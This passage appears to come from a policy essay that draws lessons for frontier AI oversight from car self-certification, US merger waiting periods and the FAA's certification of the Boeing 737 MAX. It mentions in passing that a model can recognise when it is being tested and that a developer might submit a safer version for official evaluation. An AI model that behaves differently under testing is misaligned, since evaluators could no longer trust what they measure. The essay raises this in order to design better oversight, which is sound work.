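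The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks cars after they go on sale. It can take any new car from a dealer and test it, so the maker can't prepare a special car for the test. The American Automotive Policy Council, a lobby group for US carmakers, calls this "trust-but verify". If a car fails, the maker faces a recall and possibly large fines.

*Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles* (Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues, 2015) is the best available comparison of the results. Carmakers paid for the study. The researchers used detailed crash records from Europe and the US to estimate the risk of death or serious injury for people in the front seats. They then applied both estimates to the same sets of crashes, to separate the safety of the cars from differences in how and where people drive.

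| Crashes | Risk in US-standard cars | Risk in EU-standard cars | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front and side, as in Europe | 6.5% | 5.2% | −1.3 (−8.4 to 5.9) |
| Rollover, as in the US | 7.1% | 13% | 5.7 (−6.4 to 17.9) |
| Rollover, as in Europe | 6.7% | 10% | 3.6 (−5.5 to 12.8) |

European cars appear safer in front and side crashes, and American cars appear safer in rollovers. All three intervals include zero, so on this method alone the cars could be equally safe. A second method, which compared how well gaps of different sizes fitted the data, strongly supported both differences.

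If government approval made cars much safer in general, European cars would probably do better in both kinds of crash. Differences in what the two sets of standards require explain the mixed result more easily than a large advantage for either way of enforcing them. But Flannagan and colleagues compared whole regulatory systems, without isolating the effect of approval or self-certification, and they warn that buyers' preferences or consumer safety ratings could also explain the gaps. The study is a reason to doubt that self-certification is disastrous, but it cannot show that the two approaches work equally well.

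The two systems differ more clearly when a technology is new. Self-certification allows a product that no standard covers to go on sale and officials to learn from its accidents, while type approval keeps it off the road until it meets rules that may not have been written yet. For example, according to ETSC's *Briefing on risks to the EU vehicle market and road safety*, reposted in April 2025, Tesla could legally offer its "Full Self Driving" system on American roads, where it had to report incidents and was under federal investigation, but European rules did not permit the system.

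Frontier AI lacks settled standards, so it is much more like the driving software than the crash test. CAISI could still copy one feature of the American system by buying ordinary access to a released model and testing what customers get. This would expose a developer that had submitted a safer version for the official test. It would not cover models that a company uses only internally, and a model, unlike a car, can recognise that it is being tested.

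### Mergers

In the US, two companies that plan a large merger must notify the government and wait, but they do not need its permission. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 normally sets a first waiting period of 30 days. If the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department wants to know more, it can issue a "Second Request" for documents and data. Once both companies have substantially complied, the government has another 30 days. The companies may then merge unless the government has persuaded a judge to stop them.

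The FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* explains why Congress wanted the delay. Until 1976, companies often completed harmful mergers before officials had time to study them. Even when the government later proved in court that a merger was illegal, judges were often unwilling to break up the combined company. Publishing model weights poses the same problem because it is also hard to reverse.

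Most deals pass quickly. Companies reported 2,006 transactions in the 2025 fiscal year, and officials issued 41 Second Requests, in about 2% of the deals where they could have. They took enforcement action against 18 deals, including two that companies had not reported under the act. Five of these actions began as contested lawsuits. In the other 13, the companies settled, changed the deal or abandoned it. Officials can therefore influence companies even when they would have to win in court to stop a deal, provided the companies think they might lose.

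Fines contribute less to compliance. A company that merges without waiting faces a penalty of up to $53,088 a day, or about $19 million a year. That is under 2% of the value of a $1 billion deal, and nearly a third of the deals reported in 2025 were larger.

Two deals by Edwards Lifesciences, a maker of heart valves, show how much more the waiting period can do than a later fine. Edwards bought one rival, JC Medical, without notifying the government, so officials could not examine the deal in advance. Edwards and the seller later agreed to pay $12 million, which the FTC describes as the largest penalty ever for failing to file. A day after completing that purchase, according to the FTC's complaint, Edwards agreed to buy another rival, JenaValve, for $945 million. Officials were able to examine this deal in advance, and the FTC sued before it closed. A judge blocked the deal, and Edwards abandoned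 it.

The second waiting period also starts only when the companies have handed over what officials asked for. A similar rule for AI would fix the deadlines in some proposals, which could expire while testers are still waiting for access. Suppose testers have 30 days to examine a model and, on day 30, ask for a version without its safeguards. If the developer supplies it in 10 days, a merger-style rule would allow release 30 days later, on day 70, which is late enough to finish a 60-day evaluation. If the developer takes 50 days, it has to wait until day 110. Stalling therefore gains the developer nothing, and because the second period has a fixed length, officials cannot extend the wait by working slowly.

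The law also forbids companies to start combining their businesses before the waiting period ends. In a case that ended in February 2026, three oil companies had to pay $5.6 million because the buyers had taken over important parts of the seller's daily operations during that period. The nearest equivalent in AI is a developer that starts using a model for internal work while it is still being evaluated. An AI law that copied only the ban on completing the deal early would not cover this internal use.

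Merger reviewers have two advantages that AI testers lack. Much of their evidence already exists in the companies' files, whereas AI testers have to create theirs by running tests. Judges can also draw on more than a century of competition cases, but there is no comparable body of decisions on when an AI model is too dangerous. AI testers would also probably need to look closely at far more than 2% of new frontier models.

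### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, giving it the kind of government approval that supporters of an aviation-style regime want for AI. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

Both crashes involved flight control software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the two sensors that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. When that sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, more than 20 times on the first flight, until the pilots lost control.

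The FAA had let Boeing do much of the checking. American law allows the agency to appoint a manufacturer's employees to judge, on the agency's behalf, whether a design meets the rules. The FAA has delegated this work for more than 50 years because it has limited staff and manufacturers know their products best.

The Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee concluded in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that these employees could not act independently of Boeing. In several cases they did not pass important safety information to the FAA, because no rule required them to. In November 2016, four months before the plane was certified, 39% of them reported "undue pressure" in an internal Boeing survey.

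The report comes from one party's staff, but auditors at the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General reached similar conclusions in 2021. They found that Boeing's arrangements did not make these employees independent enough. They also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

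Part of the reason is that Boeing did not tell the FAA everything. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that Boeing changed MCAS during development without submitting certification documents about the changes. ASIS International, summarising the House report, adds that Boeing concealed a test in which one of its pilots found an MCAS failure "catastrophic". The FAA could have withheld the certificate, but it didn't know it had a reason to.

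The agency was also badly outnumbered. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. The EU AI Office's evaluation unit had fewer when enforcement of the AI Act began.

Some problems with the FAA's oversight of Boeing persisted after the 737 MAX crashes. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions when the agency was deciding whether to let the plane fly again. In October 2024, the DOT Office of Inspector General judged the agency's oversight of Boeing's production lines still "not effective" in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues*.

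The Boeing case shows that the power to refuse approval adds little protection when the people who run the tests depend on the applicant and control what the authority learns. The Gujarat experiment found a similar weakness in auditors whom factories chose and paid. The Boeing case doesn't show that licensing makes aircraft less safe. The inspector general says the FAA has historically had an excellent safety record, and letting Boeing certify the plane without the FAA might have produced the same fault or worse ones.

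AI officials would face even more pressure to delegate, since new models come out far more often than new types of airliner. They might also have less experience to learn from. Investigators could compare two similar crashes and identify the cause, but the first disaster involving a frontier model could be far larger than a plane crash.

### What the stronger rules share

Each of the more successful rules has a standard that existed before the dispute began, though the standard need not be a number. The test in American merger law is only whether a deal may substantially reduce competition. It works because independent judges apply it and companies can study earlier cases. Car standards are more precise, but they don't cover every feature. The US had planned to require automatic emergency braking in new cars from 2029, but the Trump administration suspended that work, according to ETSC. Until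 the rule exists, carmakers have no standard for automatic emergency braking to certify against.

Officials also need the power to demand evidence before they can prove danger. REACH and the merger law give them this power, but the American chemicals act withheld it for 40 years. Congress should define the power clearly, because courts can narrow it. The merger agencies introduced a longer notification form in February 2025, arguing that the previous one, nearly 50 years old, collected too little information to assess modern deals. A federal court struck down the new form a year later, and the agencies had to return to the old one while they appealed.

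Regulators then have to act on the evidence. The EPA's results on its three dangerous chemicals led to no restrictions, whereas merger officials often get companies to change or drop a deal without a trial. Four industries that differ in many other ways are too few to prove that these features caused the better outcomes, but each failure shows which step was missing.

Legal power is not enough if officials rarely use it. By 2015 the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing, and it settled them for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if Boeing broke the agreement. Boeing had made over $80 billion in gross profit during the years when most of the violations occurred. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee cites a 2019 Washington Post report that Boeing had failed to meet some of its obligations and that the FAA had not sought the extra money.

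The FAA could also have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash. Instead, it sent airlines an emergency directive on how pilots should respond to the fault and let the planes keep flying until the second crash. Investigators had not finished their report on the first crash. Officials deciding whether to stop an AI model will usually have to act on evidence that is just as incomplete.
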